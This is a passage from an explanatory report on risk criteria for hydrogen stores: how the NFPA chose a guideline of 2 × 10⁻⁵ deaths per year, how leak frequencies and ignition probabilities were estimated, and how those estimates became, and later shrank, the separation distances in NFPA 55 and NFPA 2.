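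The match is misleading because the two figures measure different things. The petrol figure counts all deaths at a station, including those of customers, employees and passers-by, whereas the guideline allows a hydrogen store to impose that much risk on a single neighbour. No individual's risk can exceed the total for everyone, so any one person at an average petrol station faces a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, and almost certainly much less. If a hundred people shared the risk equally, each would face 2 × 10⁻⁷.

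In practice, nobody stands at the fence all year. A neighbour who spent an hour a day there would face a risk of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year from a store that just met the guideline. But other people may be there for the rest of the day. If the car park next door always held ten people, all at the guideline risk, the expected number of deaths would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, ten times the petrol figure.

The result also depends on which fires are counted. Most of the recorded fires started in vehicles, and only about 4% involved petrol spills, the nearest equivalent to a hydrogen leak. Spills alone account for about 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per station per year, a quarter of the number that the group matched. The data also cover only about ten deaths, two a year for five years, and chance alone could easily change that total by a third.

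#### Other countries' limits

In 2009, LaChance and colleagues surveyed five countries and found that almost all used an upper limit of 10⁻⁵. That same year, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency described the rules in several European countries, including those of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The limits below are those reported in the two surveys.

| Place | Individual risk per year |
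|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Intolerable above 10⁻⁴; broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁵ for existing sites until 2010; 10⁻⁶ for new sites, and for all sites from 2010 |
| Flanders | 10⁻⁵ for neighbouring businesses; 10⁻⁶ for housing; 10⁻⁷ for schools and hospitals |
| Hungary | Upper limit 10⁻⁵; lower limit 10⁻⁶ |
| Czech Republic | 10⁻⁵ for existing sites; 10⁻⁶ for new ones |
| Australia | 10⁻⁵ for new sites |

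LaChance and colleagues describe the guideline as in general agreement with the common upper limit, though it is twice as high. The gap is wider for new installations, which include any hydrogen store built under a new code. Dutch and Czech limits for new installations were twenty times stricter than the guideline. The guideline assumes that someone is always at the fence, but this doesn't explain the difference, because limits of this kind usually also assume that a person is always at a fixed place.

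Some of these figures are now out of date. The Dutch interim limit for existing sites was due to end in 2010, and the Netherlands has since changed its method for planning around hazardous sites. A committee that wanted to cite any of these countries as a precedent would have to check that country's current law.

#### Fires

Fires of all kinds kill about 1.2 in 100,000 Americans a year. The guideline is about 1.7 times this rate, although LaChance and colleagues describe the two as roughly equal. A person at the fence would face the hydrogen risk as well as the ordinary one, so their chance of dying in a fire would more than double. Fires involving highly flammable materials such as hydrogen kill about 2 in 10 million Americans a year, a hundredth of the guideline.

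The comparisons show that 2 × 10⁻⁵ is towards the lenient end of the range that regulators and industry bodies have used. They don't show that it is the right number, and a group could have defended 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the same data.

### One person or a crowd

All the limits in the table above are for individual risk, which doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. Regulators usually show societal risk, which does, as an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere.

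In the yard with three leak sizes, suppose that the fence is 12 metres from the cylinders, that 20 people are always in the car park beyond it, and that a jet from the large leak kills all of them if it points their way. This happens with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, so each person's individual risk is 10⁻⁵ per year, half the guideline. If a market replaces the car park and brings 200 people to the same spot, each person's risk stays the same, but the accident now kills 200 people.

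Suppose the limit line is F = 10⁻³/N. Accidents that kill 20 people may happen up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and accidents that kill 200 up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ times. The yard meets this limit with the car park but not with the market. A regulator who is more averse to disasters can use a steeper line, such as F = 10⁻³/N². This line allows accidents that kill 20 people only 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, so the yard fails even with the car park.

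Deciding how much steeper the line should be, if at all, is another value judgement. The neutral position is that a hundred accidents with one death each are as bad as one accident with a hundred deaths. Griesmeyer and Okrent argue against this on the grounds that society can plan for steady yearly losses but may struggle to recover from a catastrophe. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety took a middle course in 1980 by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths counted as about 250.

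Countries also differ in where they apply societal limits. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that Flanders set none for accidents with fewer than ten deaths and relied on individual risk for those. France used a grid of severity and frequency classes instead of a curve. A plant could not get approval if an accident there would expose more than ten people to the most serious effects, however rare the accident was.

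The hydrogen group left out societal risk because it was writing for sites with unknown neighbours. In 1967, Adams and Stone had argued against limits on total casualties for reactors on different grounds, that uncertainty about the release would outweigh any difference between sites. Both arguments have some force. But a code based only on individual risk sets the same distance beside an empty field as beside a stadium, so any extra protection for the stadium has to come from local planners or a separate rule.

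### Why the number is a guideline

The task group used 2 × 10⁻⁵ as a guideline rather than a hard limit because, as LaChance and colleagues explain, too little is known about hydrogen accidents to decide on the QRA result alone. A hard limit would pass a store with a calculated risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and reject one at 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, although the error in either figure could be far larger than the difference between them. This mattered in practice because the calculated risks for typical stores were close to the guideline.

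The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instead used fixed risk criteria for its own hydrogen standard, at least for smaller systems. LaChance, Middleton and Groth, in *Comparison of NFPA and ISO Approaches for Evaluating Separation Distances*, describe ISO's method as risk-based, with a criterion of 10⁻⁵ for some targets and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for those thought to need more protection, such as the air intakes of occupied buildings. The 10⁻⁵ came from an International Energy Agency group on hydrogen safety. Nobody documented a basis for the 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a fixed criterion can look more rigorous than a guideline even when it has less support.

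A hard limit can still allow for uncertainty. Bowen suggested that where a catastrophe was possible, the operator should show with about 99% confidence that its frequency was below 10⁻⁵, instead of claiming an even lower frequency that nobody could verify. A 1978 proposal for Canadian reactors required analysts to assume that each safety system would be unavailable at least one time in a thousand, however reliable it appeared. Both rules make it harder to meet a limit by using optimistic inputs. A guideline lacks this protection unless the committee specifies how far a result may exceed it and for what reasons.

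### Who should decide

Critics of numerical guidelines object that engineers can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide that other people should bear it. A person at a hydrogen facility's fence may never use hydrogen and had no say in the guideline. Many of the engineers involved agreed with at least part of this objection. The NRC's advisory committee described setting the criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", and Carter and colleagues write that risk criteria have to reflect the social and cultural setting in which people use them.

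Griesmeyer and Okrent argue that people do not generally know about the risks they already take, such as those of driving or buying petrol, and will not generally go on accepting them. This weakens the common defence that the number only reflects risks the public already accepts. Drivers also get something in return for their risk, which the person at the fence may not. People could be surveyed directly, but their answers depend on how the questions are worded, and their perception of a risk can differ systematically from the measured risk. Experts have biases too and tend to underestimate risks.

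A committee that sets a distance of 5 metres by judgement, without stating a risk figure, has still decided how much risk the neighbours will bear. A stated figure at least gives the neighbours something to dispute. This is a good argument for publishing a guideline, but it doesn't settle who should choose it.

The NRC has the stronger record on that question. In 1981 it held two workshops for industry, public interest groups and universities, and asked participants what degree of safety was desirable as well as what risk analysts could calculate. It then published a draft for comment and tried the goals for two years before adopting them. LaChance and colleagues say that a hydrogen guideline should likewise reflect the consensus of everyone with a stake in it, but a task group within a standards body made the choice. States and cities give the NFPA code public authority when they adopt it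 into law, but they adopt a table of distances in metres, and the officials who vote on it may never see the 2 × 10⁻⁵ guideline behind it.

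## Estimating how often accidents happen

To compare a hydrogen store with a guideline of 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per year, analysts calculate the store's risk, starting with how often its equipment leaks. For common equipment, they can divide the number of recorded leaks by the total time in service. If a company's valves leak 20 times in 10,000 valve-years, the frequency is 0.002 leaks per valve per year. LaChance and colleagues had too little data on hydrogen equipment to do this. Members of the Compressed Gas Association gave them confidential leak records, but for many components and leak sizes there were no recorded leaks.

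When equipment has no recorded leaks, a statistician can set an upper bound on the leak frequency instead of using the implausible estimate of zero. If the equipment runs for t years without a leak, the true frequency is below about 3/t per year with 95% confidence. For hydrogen pipes, the bound was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per metre per year, which implies roughly 160,000 metre-years without a recorded leak, or a kilometre of pipe running for 160 years. The bound is the same for pinholes and complete ruptures, although ruptures are surely rarer.

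### Starting from other industries

LaChance's team therefore used Bayesian updating, a method for combining general knowledge with a small amount of specific data. The analyst first lists the plausible leak frequencies and gives each a weight, which together form the prior. Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights to fit the records:

P(frequency | records) = P(records | frequency) × P(frequency) / P(records)

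The analyst raises the weight of frequencies that would have made the actual records likely and lowers the weight of the rest. The adjusted weights are called the posterior. When new records arrive, the analyst repeats the step with the posterior as the new prior.

For the prior, LaChance and colleagues collected published leak frequencies from chemical plants, nuclear power stations, offshore oil and gas, and compressed gas. They sorted leaks into five sizes, from 0.01% to 100% of the flow area, and assumed that leak frequency plotted against leak size forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. For pipes they had 60 published frequencies, all for leaks of 1% or more, so they extended the line to estimate the frequencies of smaller leaks.

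A simplified version of the update treats the prior as an imaginary service record. If the prior is worth a leaks in b metre-years, and the real record shows x leaks in t metre-years, the updated frequency is:

(a + x) / (b + t)

The average rate from other industries for a 0.1% pipe leak was 1 × 10⁻⁴ per metre per year, or one leak in 10,000 metre-years. Adding 160,000 metre-years with no leaks gives one leak in 170,000 metre-years, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per metre per year. Sandia's fuller model gave 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.

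The same records have less effect on the estimate for ruptures. The average from other industries was 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per metre-year, or about one rupture in 190,000 metre-years, and the simple formula only cuts this by about half. Analysts already expected fewer than one rupture in the 160,000 metre-years on record, so the records add little evidence about how often ruptures happen. In Sandia's model, the median also fell by about half, but the average fell further because the records made the highest frequencies implausible.

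| Component and leak size | Average from other industries, per year | Average after hydrogen records, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe, 0.1% leak (per metre) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pipe, rupture (per metre) | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Valve, 0.1% leak | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Valve, rupture | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Joint, rupture | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hose, 0.01% leak | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

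The prior for hoses implies that each hose has 37 tiny leaks a year, probably because the straight line does not hold for leaks that small. Adding the hydrogen records corrected this error, but only because hoses had been in service long enough for such frequent leaks to show up.

The choice of industries also affects the estimates. Only 4 of the 60 pipe rates came from compressed gas, which LaChance and colleagues considered probably the closest match to hydrogen. When they used those four alone, the rates in the prior rose by a factor of 2 to 10 at every leak size. The final hydrogen estimates also rose for leaks larger than 1% of the flow area, where the hydrogen records had little influence. These leaks are the most likely to reach someone at the fence, so errors in their estimated rates matter most, yet those estimates rely most on data from other industries. Leaving out the nuclear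 industry's valve rates, by contrast, changed almost nothing, because they were in the middle of the other industries' rates.

A record of no leaks may also mean that leaks occurred but nobody noticed them. Sandia's analysts couldn't separate the data by operating pressure, and outsiders can't check confidential records.

The analyst estimates the leak frequency of a whole store by adding up the frequencies of its parts. One of Sandia's example systems, with ten cylinders on a trailer, had an estimated frequency of 0.03 per year for a 0.1% leak, or about once in 33 years. With thirty cylinders and their extra valves and joints, the frequency doubled. These totals include only random component failures, not operator mistakes, vehicle collisions or natural hazards, so the true frequency could be higher.

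### Whether the gas ignites

Most hydrogen leaks disperse harmlessly. Published probabilities of immediate ignition, which causes a jet fire, range from 0.0001 to 0.9. Probabilities of delayed ignition, which causes a flash fire, range from 0.004 to 0.5.

Part of this range reflects the size of the leak. The NFPA group chose immediate ignition probabilities of 0.008 for hydrogen leaks below 0.125 kilograms per second, 0.053 for medium leaks, and 0.23 for leaks above 6.25 kilograms per second. But LaChance and colleagues found that published values could differ by a factor of a thousand even for the same situation.

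For the yard with three leak sizes, the earlier calculation assumed that one leak in a hundred both ignites and points at the person by the fence. Suppose instead that one leak in ten points at the person, and that the probability of ignition is the same for all leak sizes. The individual risk is then the leak frequency × 0.1 × the probability of ignition. Medium and large leaks, the only ones that matter between 4 and 12 metres, together happen 0.005 times a year.

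| Probability of ignition | Individual risk between 4 and 12 m | Distance that meets the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | None needed |
| 0.008 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 m |
| 0.053 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 m |
| 0.9 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 m |

The leak frequency is the same in every row, but the required distance ranges from zero to the reach of the worst accident. An analyst would not apply 0.9 to a small leak, so the true uncertainty is narrower than the range in the table. Even so, raising the value from 0.008 to 0.053 triples the distance.

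Accident databases are a poor guide to how often hydrogen leaks ignite. The OECD review *Risk-based Regulatory Design for the Safe Use of Hydrogen* notes that fires and explosions make up 84% of the hydrogen accidents in one database. If that share were used as the probability of ignition, it would be about a hundred times the NFPA group's value for small releases. A likely reason for the difference is that companies seldom report leaks that cause no harm. LaChance's team called for experiments to measure the probability of ignition directly.

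### What has changed since 2009

Sandia now offers this kind of calculation in HyRAM+, a free program that combines leak frequencies, ignition probabilities, and models of fires and explosions. An analyst enters the numbers of valves, joints, and other parts, and the program calculates the risk. HyRAM+ makes it easier to repeat an assessment or test a different assumption, but the result still depends on the leak frequencies and ignition probabilities the analyst uses.

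Newer leak rates differ widely from older ones. In 2020 Sandia analysed a hydrogen plant near a nuclear power station, combining hydrogen records with offshore oil data. The OECD review reports the resulting pipe frequencies as about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per metre per year for a very small leak and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a rupture. Sandia's 2009 averages were roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times higher. The review treats the new figures as a sign of low risk, but it also cites a failure rate from the gas company Air Liquide for long-distance hydrogen pipelines, equivalent to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per metre per year. That is some forty times the 2020 figure for very small leaks, though such pipelines differ from plant piping. The gap between Sandia's two studies more likely reflects different data, units or definitions than better pipes. An analyst should find the reason before using either set.

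More years of operation should improve the estimates if companies record small leaks and hours of service as well as accidents. Public accident databases generally lack this information.

### When different teams assess the same plant

Because the inputs are uncertain, competent analysts can also disagree about the risk at a single site. Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine (2011), in *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot*, describe a Dutch exercise in which five consultancies calculated the risks of the same hypothetical plant. The results, published in 2001, differed at least tenfold for both individual and societal risk. With a legal limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for nearby homes, one consultancy could have put a house below the limit, at 3 × 10⁻⁷, and another could have put it above, at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

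Lenoble and colleagues then compared the French and Dutch approaches. Two public institutes, INERIS in France and RIVM in the Netherlands, each used its own country's approach to assess the same imaginary fuel depot. The depot had seven tanks of crude oil, jet fuel, petrol and heating oil inside two bunds (walled basins that catch spills). It also had a pipeline, pumps and an area for filling tanker lorries. A village, a school, shops and one isolated house were nearby.

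INERIS built up its frequencies from causes and safeguards, and expressed them as ranges. RIVM used fixed values from a national manual.

| Event | INERIS, per year | RIVM, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small spill into the bund, per tank | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Small pipeline leak | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pipeline rupture | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Explosion inside a tank | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Not considered |
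| Whole tank emptying in 10 minutes, per tank | Not considered | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

INERIS's frequency for a small spill from a tank was 10 to 100 times RIVM's, but INERIS assumed that 1% of petrol or crude oil spills in a bund would catch fire, while RIVM assumed that 6.5% would ignite at once. Multiplying spill frequency by ignition probability gives a fire frequency of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for INERIS and 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ for RIVM, so INERIS's fire frequency is only 1.5 to 15 times RIVM's.

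Despite these differences, the French and Dutch zones where new building would be banned matched closely on most sides of the depot, which Lenoble and colleagues call surprising. One explanation is that pool fires, which both teams assessed similarly, account for much of the risk close to the site. Another is that the remaining differences largely cancelled out. RIVM included large releases that INERIS left out, but French rules count people as endangered at lower levels of heat and blast.

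The match is therefore weak evidence that either map is right. At the depot's north-east corner, sudden ten-minute releases from three tanks caused about 97% of the risk that RIVM calculated, but INERIS did not consider such releases. At another depot, with different tanks or neighbours, the differences between the methods might add up instead of cancelling out.

### Dealing with the spread

In a sensitivity test, an analyst changes one input at a time to see how the result responds. In one test, LaChance and colleagues first assumed that a jet fire kills anyone it touches, then assumed three minutes of exposure to 4.7 kW/m² instead. The calculated risk from jet fires fell by half with Tsao and Perry's formula and by about 90% with Eisenberg's. They also carried the uncertainty in their inputs through the whole calculation, and the 95th percentile of the final risk was about ten times the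 5th.

Such tests take time and give the committee a range when it may have wanted a single number. They also cover only the assumptions the analyst decides to vary. LaChance's team acknowledged that the choice of prior was an important source of uncertainty but did not test alternative priors.

A regulator can instead prescribe the data and software. After the consultancies' results, the Dutch government required analysts to use one manual and one program, SAFETI-NL. Two consultants assessing the same depot should now get similar answers, and a company can't lower its calculated risk by choosing a favourable method. But a prescribed frequency can still be wrong, and if it is ten times too low, it is too low at every site in the country.

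Some of the Dutch frequencies come from simple arithmetic. The manual starts from a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year for a major release from a pressurised tank, splits it equally between two kinds of release, and multiplies each half by ten for tanks at atmospheric pressure. This gives the 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year for a tank emptying in ten minutes. For these tanks, the manual sets the rate of small leaks at ten times the combined rate of major releases, or 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

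Prescribed frequencies also barely reflect prevention measures. Suppose an operator installs an independent alarm and valve that stop 90% of overfills. Analysts linked 17 accidents in a database to the ten-minute release, and 7 of those were overfills. The device should therefore cut the frequency of that release by about 37% (0.9 × 7/17), but the official calculation uses 5 × 10⁻⁶ either way. Dutch law allows an operator to use a different frequency if the authorities approve, and researchers are working on a method that would account for such devices.

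The French approach already gives this credit. If a tank would overfill once in 10 to 100 years, and an alarm fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, INERIS moves the event into the next lower range, once in 100 to 1,000 years. This approach takes more work at each site and relies more on the assessors' judgement. The ranges can also understate risk. When several causes can produce the same spill, INERIS gives the spill the range of its most frequent cause. Ten causes at 0.005 per year each would add up to 0.05 per year, but the spill would stay in the range of 0.001 to 0.01.

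A third option is to add a safety margin. LaChance and colleagues assumed that every leak comes from a round hole pointing straight at the person, and that the gas loses no pressure before it reaches the hole. These assumptions lengthen the safety distances, which therefore require more land. They also make it hard to know how cautious the final figure is, because nobody has measured whether their effect outweighs that of the operator mistakes and vehicle collisions that the calculation leaves out.

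### Whether the estimates are good enough for regulation

Critics argue that numbers this uncertain should not decide whether someone may build a plant or live beside one. The five consultancies' results are good evidence for this view. If the answer can change tenfold with the consultant, whether a plant meets a strict limit depends partly on whom the company hired. Prescribing the method removes that problem, but only by having everyone make the same assumptions.

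Defenders of risk assessment reply that it can still rank hazards when the absolute figures are wrong. If the true probability of ignition is ten times the assumed one for every leak, the total risk is ten times higher, but the most dangerous component is the same. In one of Sandia's example systems, the trailer carrying the cylinders contributed about three times as much risk as everything else combined, mostly through its valves and hoses. An operator could reasonably improve those parts first without trusting the estimate of total risk.

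This reply works only when an error affects all the components about equally. With the rates from other industries, a joint is about thirty times as likely to rupture as a valve. After Sandia added the hydrogen records, the estimated rupture rate for the valve was more than twice that for the joint. An operator deciding which to inspect more often would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of rates.

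A better argument for making the estimates is that they show where people disagree. The French and Dutch teams can trace much of their disagreement to the ten-minute release. RIVM uses it partly to represent overfilled tanks, such as the one that led to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. INERIS expects an overfill to produce a smaller cloud that stays close to the bund. Engineers can investigate this difference with experiments and accident records. If each team had published only a map of where not to build, the maps would have looked much the same, and neither team would have had a reason to investigate.

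## Turning the estimates into a rule: hydrogen separation distances

The NFPA's hydrogen group had to give builders a distance in metres, even though its leak frequencies could be wrong by a factor of ten. It used the frequencies only to choose the size of leak that the code should plan for. It then used physical calculations to set the distances, so the finished rule contains no frequencies.

### A table sorted by volume

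Before 2010, NFPA 55, the association's code for compressed gases, sorted hydrogen stores by the volume of gas they held. So did the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose table goes back to a 1969 NFPA standard. Ehrhart and colleagues note that the NFPA issued six more editions of that standard and then merged it into NFPA 55 in 2003, while OSHA's requirements did not change. LaChance and colleagues give the distances in the 2005 edition of NFPA 55, in metres:

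| What the distance protects | Under 99 m³ | 99 to 425 m³ | Over 425 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property line | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Parked vehicles and pavements off site | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Ignition sources | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Buildings with combustible walls | 3.1 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Outdoor public gatherings | 7.6 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

The minimum distance from the cylinders to the property line was 1.5 metres, however much hydrogen the site held. That was a third of the minimum distance to a parked car, and nobody recorded why the distances were set this way.

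Volume is also a poor guide to how far a leak reaches. The pressure and the width of the hole determine the length of the flame, while the volume mainly determines how long it burns. LaChance and colleagues modelled a leak of 1% of the pipe's flow area at 104 megapascals (MPa), about a thousand times atmospheric pressure. A store of 11.3 cubic metres emptied in 8 minutes and one of 99 cubic metres in 70 minutes. Above 99 cubic metres, extra gas made little difference to the chance of death from radiant heat. The old table distinguished between volumes in that range but had no column for pressure, although designers were starting to plan stations with storage at 70 MPa or more.

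### Three holes without a reason

Sandia's first attempt at a replacement was its consequence-only work for the International Fire Code, which used holes 3.2, 6.4 and 9.5 millimetres wide. These are an eighth, a quarter and three-eighths of an inch, so Sandia may have chosen them more for convenience than because of evidence.

In the models that LaChance and colleagues later published, the distance unburnt gas travels is proportional to the width of the hole. At 20.7 MPa, a common storage pressure, hydrogen falls to 4% of the air about 4.3 metres away for every millimetre of hole width. The three holes give distances of roughly 14, 27 and 41 metres, compared with the 3.1 metres that the fire code required at the property line.

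Without grounds for preferring one hole size, an engineer could have calculated correctly and either defended the existing codes by assuming a half-millimetre hole or made almost every urban site illegal by assuming a full rupture.

### Choosing the leak

The NFPA group then asked Sandia to choose the hole size using leak frequencies. The group first decided that the distance should cover 95% of expected leaks, because decision makers in other fields often use a figure between 90% and 99%.

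The hole size that covers 95% of leaks varies widely between components. About 95% of valve leaks are smaller than 0.05% of the flow area, but covering 95% of joint leaks takes a hole of about 20%. Averaging across components would count a joint that seldom leaks as heavily as a valve that leaks often, so Sandia added up the leaks from every part of an example storage system, a trailer of ten cylinders with its valves, hoses and pipes. In that system, 95% of leaks were no larger than 0.1% of the flow area.

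In the pipe that the group considered typical for this pressure, a 0.1% leak is a hole 0.6 millimetres wide, and the 4% boundary is about 2.6 metres away. A rule based on leak frequency alone would therefore have set a distance similar to those in the old codes.

The group rejected the 0.1% leak for two reasons. First, the example store would have one about every 33 years, so a leak of that size could be expected during the life of the site, and the separation distance should allow for larger ones. Second, LaChance and colleagues calculated that larger leaks would expose a person standing at the 0.1% distance to a risk well above the guideline of 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per year. They describe the risk at distances based on leaks of 1% to 10% as "reasonably close" to the guideline.

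The group chose 3%, which covers 97% of expected leaks. LaFleur attributes this choice to expert opinion, but the experts were now choosing within a range set by the risk calculation.

### From the leak to the fence

The rest of the procedure is a consequence calculation. For stores between 1.7 and 20.7 MPa, the group assumed a pipe with an inside diameter of 18.97 millimetres. The diameter of the hole follows from the share of the pipe's area, x, that is open:

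hole diameter = √x × pipe diameter

For a 3% leak, the hole diameter is √0.03 × 18.97, or 3.3 millimetres, almost the same as the smallest hole in the abandoned study. The resulting distance had looked too large in the first attempt, but the group now adopted it as the rule because it could explain where the hole size came from.

LaChance and colleagues calculated how far each kind of harm extends at 20.7 MPa. The hole diameters and the 0.1% row follow from their figures.

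| Leak size | Hole | 4% hydrogen | 1.6 kW/m² | 4.7 kW/m² | Visible flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 mm | 2.6 m | – | – | – |
| 1% | 1.9 mm | 8.1 m | 4.8 m | 3.7 m | 3.4 m |
| 3% | 3.3 mm | 14.0 m | 9.5 m | 7.0 m | 5.8 m |
| 10% | 6.0 mm | 25.6 m | 19.0 m | 13.8 m | 10.6 m |
| 20% | 8.5 mm | 36.1 m | 28.1 m | 20.2 m | 15.0 m |

The group then matched each thing to be protected with a harm criterion. At the property line, the code uses the longer of the distances to 4% hydrogen and to 1.6 kW/m², which is 14.0 metres. For parked cars and for people who are not servicing the equipment, it uses the distance to 4.7 kW/m², which is 7.0 metres. For buildings with combustible walls, it uses the length of the visible flame, which is 5.8 metres.

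These distances entered the 2010 edition of NFPA 55, and the NFPA copied them into the first edition of NFPA 2, its hydrogen code, in 2011. The distance to the property line became nine times longer, and the distance to ignition sources nearly doubled. However, the required distance between a large hydrogen store and a combustible building fell from 15.2 metres to 5.8.

In the next pressure band, up to 51.7 MPa, the property line distance drops to 8.8 metres despite the higher pressure. Typical pipes in that band are only 7.9 millimetres wide, so a hole sized at 3% of the pipe is smaller. LaFleur notes that the code also gives an equation for other pipe sizes. An operator can therefore shorten the required distance by fitting narrower pipe, which limits how much gas can escape.

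The builder needs only the pressure and the pipe diameter to find the distance, and an inspector can check both. Ehrhart and colleagues call the leak size a "proxy" for the risk assessment. The assessment was done once, for a few example storage systems, and its result applies to every site.

The distances in the table don't account for the number of components in a system. A trailer with thirty cylinders leaks about twice as often as one with ten, but both get the same distance, and an operator who removes half the valves doesn't get a shorter one. LaChance and colleagues treated this as a reason to add a margin when choosing the leak size, but the margin is also the same for a small storage system that doesn't need it and a very large one that may need more.

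### How close the risk is to the guideline

The argument for the 3% leak depends largely on the phrase "reasonably close". LaChance and colleagues plotted the total risk from the example 20.7 MPa store against distance. Within 5 metres, the risk rises steeply towards the cylinders, because small, frequent leaks can reach a person there. Beyond about 10 metres, the curve is nearly flat, at close to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

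It is flat because large leaks cause most of the remaining risk. Sandia estimates that a hose has a 10% leak 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, almost as often as a 1% leak (1.7 × 10⁻⁴). At this pressure, a 10% leak releases roughly 0.3 kilograms of hydrogen per second, ten times as much as a 1% leak, which puts it in a higher band of ignition probability (0.053 instead of 0.008). Fires from 10% hose leaks should therefore be about six times as frequent as fires from 1% hose leaks. They also reach much further, so moving a fence from 10 to 15 metres adds little protection against them.

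The guideline is poorly suited to setting a distance because the curve is flat. An error of 20% in the risk could move the crossing point by ten metres or more, whereas on a steep curve it would move it by a metre or so. Under a rule based only on risk, the group would have had to accept whatever distance the calculation produced. This is a practical reason for its decision to use the risk to choose a range of leaks and then apply judgement.

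The calculated risk is far less certain than the phrase "reasonably close" implies, since its 95th percentile is about ten times its 5th. Suppose that the average risk at some distance is exactly 2 × 10⁻⁵ and that the logarithm of the risk is normally distributed. The 5th and 95th percentiles are then about 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the true risk has roughly a one in three chance of being above the guideline.

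The comparison gave the group a good reason to reject the 0.1% leak, since the risk rises sharply at such short distances. It gave no basis for choosing among the 1%, 3% and 10% leaks, even though they put the fence at 8, 14 and 26 metres respectively. LaChance and colleagues accepted the whole range, arguing that their assumptions were cautious. They did not say how far above the guideline a result could be and still count as close.

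A fixed criterion, such as ISO's 10⁻⁵ per year, leaves less room for this. If the risk curve levels off near twice that value, the fence would have to be well beyond 10 metres for the store to meet the criterion. ISO applied its criteria to smaller systems, whose narrower pipes and fewer parts give a lower curve, so the two bodies did not necessarily disagree about any particular site. ISO also kept the measures of stored gas that the NFPA dropped. LaChance and colleagues report that its 2008 specification for fuelling stations set distances of 1 to 12 metres according to pressure, volume and quantity. According to LaFleur, by 2017 Sandia was helping to lead the working groups revising ISO's method, partly to align it with other codes.

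The calculated risk has a second use in the American system, for sites that cannot meet the distance printed in the code. A designer who wants to depart from one of the code's requirements can add other safeguards and show that the risk is no higher than at a station that complies. The design is then judged against the compliant station's risk, whether or not that risk meets the guideline. LaFleur describes a reference station that supplies 300 kilograms of hydrogen a day. At a property line 60 feet (18 metres) away, its calculated risk was 2.18 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per year, slightly above the guideline. The gap may be larger for other stations.

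### Cutting the distances in half

The NFPA group soon reopened its decisions. In 2016 it proposed four changes, which LaFleur presents as removing excess caution from the earlier rule:

- It reduced the leak size from 3% to 1%, on the ground that 1% still covered 95% of leaks in the example stores.
- It raised the heat criterion at the property line from 1.6 to 4.7 kW/m², because the lower value assumed that people would stand still and make no attempt to get away from a fire.
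- It raised the gas criterion from 4% to 8% hydrogen, following work at Sandia.
- It multiplied the resulting distances by a safety factor of 1.5, because the other changes had removed so much margin.

The table below applies the changes one after another to the property-line distance for a 20.7 MPa store. The distance to 8% hydrogen is taken as half the distance to 4%.

| Change | Gas distance | Heat distance | Required distance |
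|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 rule | 14.0 m | 9.5 m | 14.0 m |
| Leak size cut to 1% | 8.1 m | 4.8 m | 8.1 m |
| Heat criterion raised to 4.7 kW/m² | 8.1 m | 3.7 m | 8.1 m |
| Gas criterion raised to 8% | 4.1 m | 3.7 m | 4.1 m |
| Safety factor of 1.5 | 6.1 m | 5.6 m | 6.1 m |

The result matches the 6 metres in LaFleur's table of proposed distances for 2019. At the highest storage pressures, the distance fell from 10 metres to 5. The distance to parked cars fell much less, from 7 metres to 6 at 20.7 MPa, because the 4.7 kW/m² criterion already applied to them.

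The safety factor cancels most of the effect of the smaller leak. Distance grows with the square root of the leak area, so multiplying the distance by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying the area by 2.25. The new rule therefore in effect plans for a leak of 2.25% instead of 3%. That change alone would have reduced the property-line distance only from 14 metres to about 12. Nearly all the rest of the reduction comes from the gas criterion. The new heat criterion also matters, because at 1.6 kW/m² the heat from a 1% leak would have kept the distance at 7.2 metres.

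The stated reason for choosing the 1% leak is weak. A 0.1% leak also covered 95% of leaks in the original analysis, but the group rejected it because of the risk from larger leaks. Coverage barely differs among the candidates, rising only to about 96% for a 1% leak and 97% for a 3% leak. A better defence is that 1% is within the range that LaChance and colleagues found reasonably close to the guideline, although at the bottom of it.

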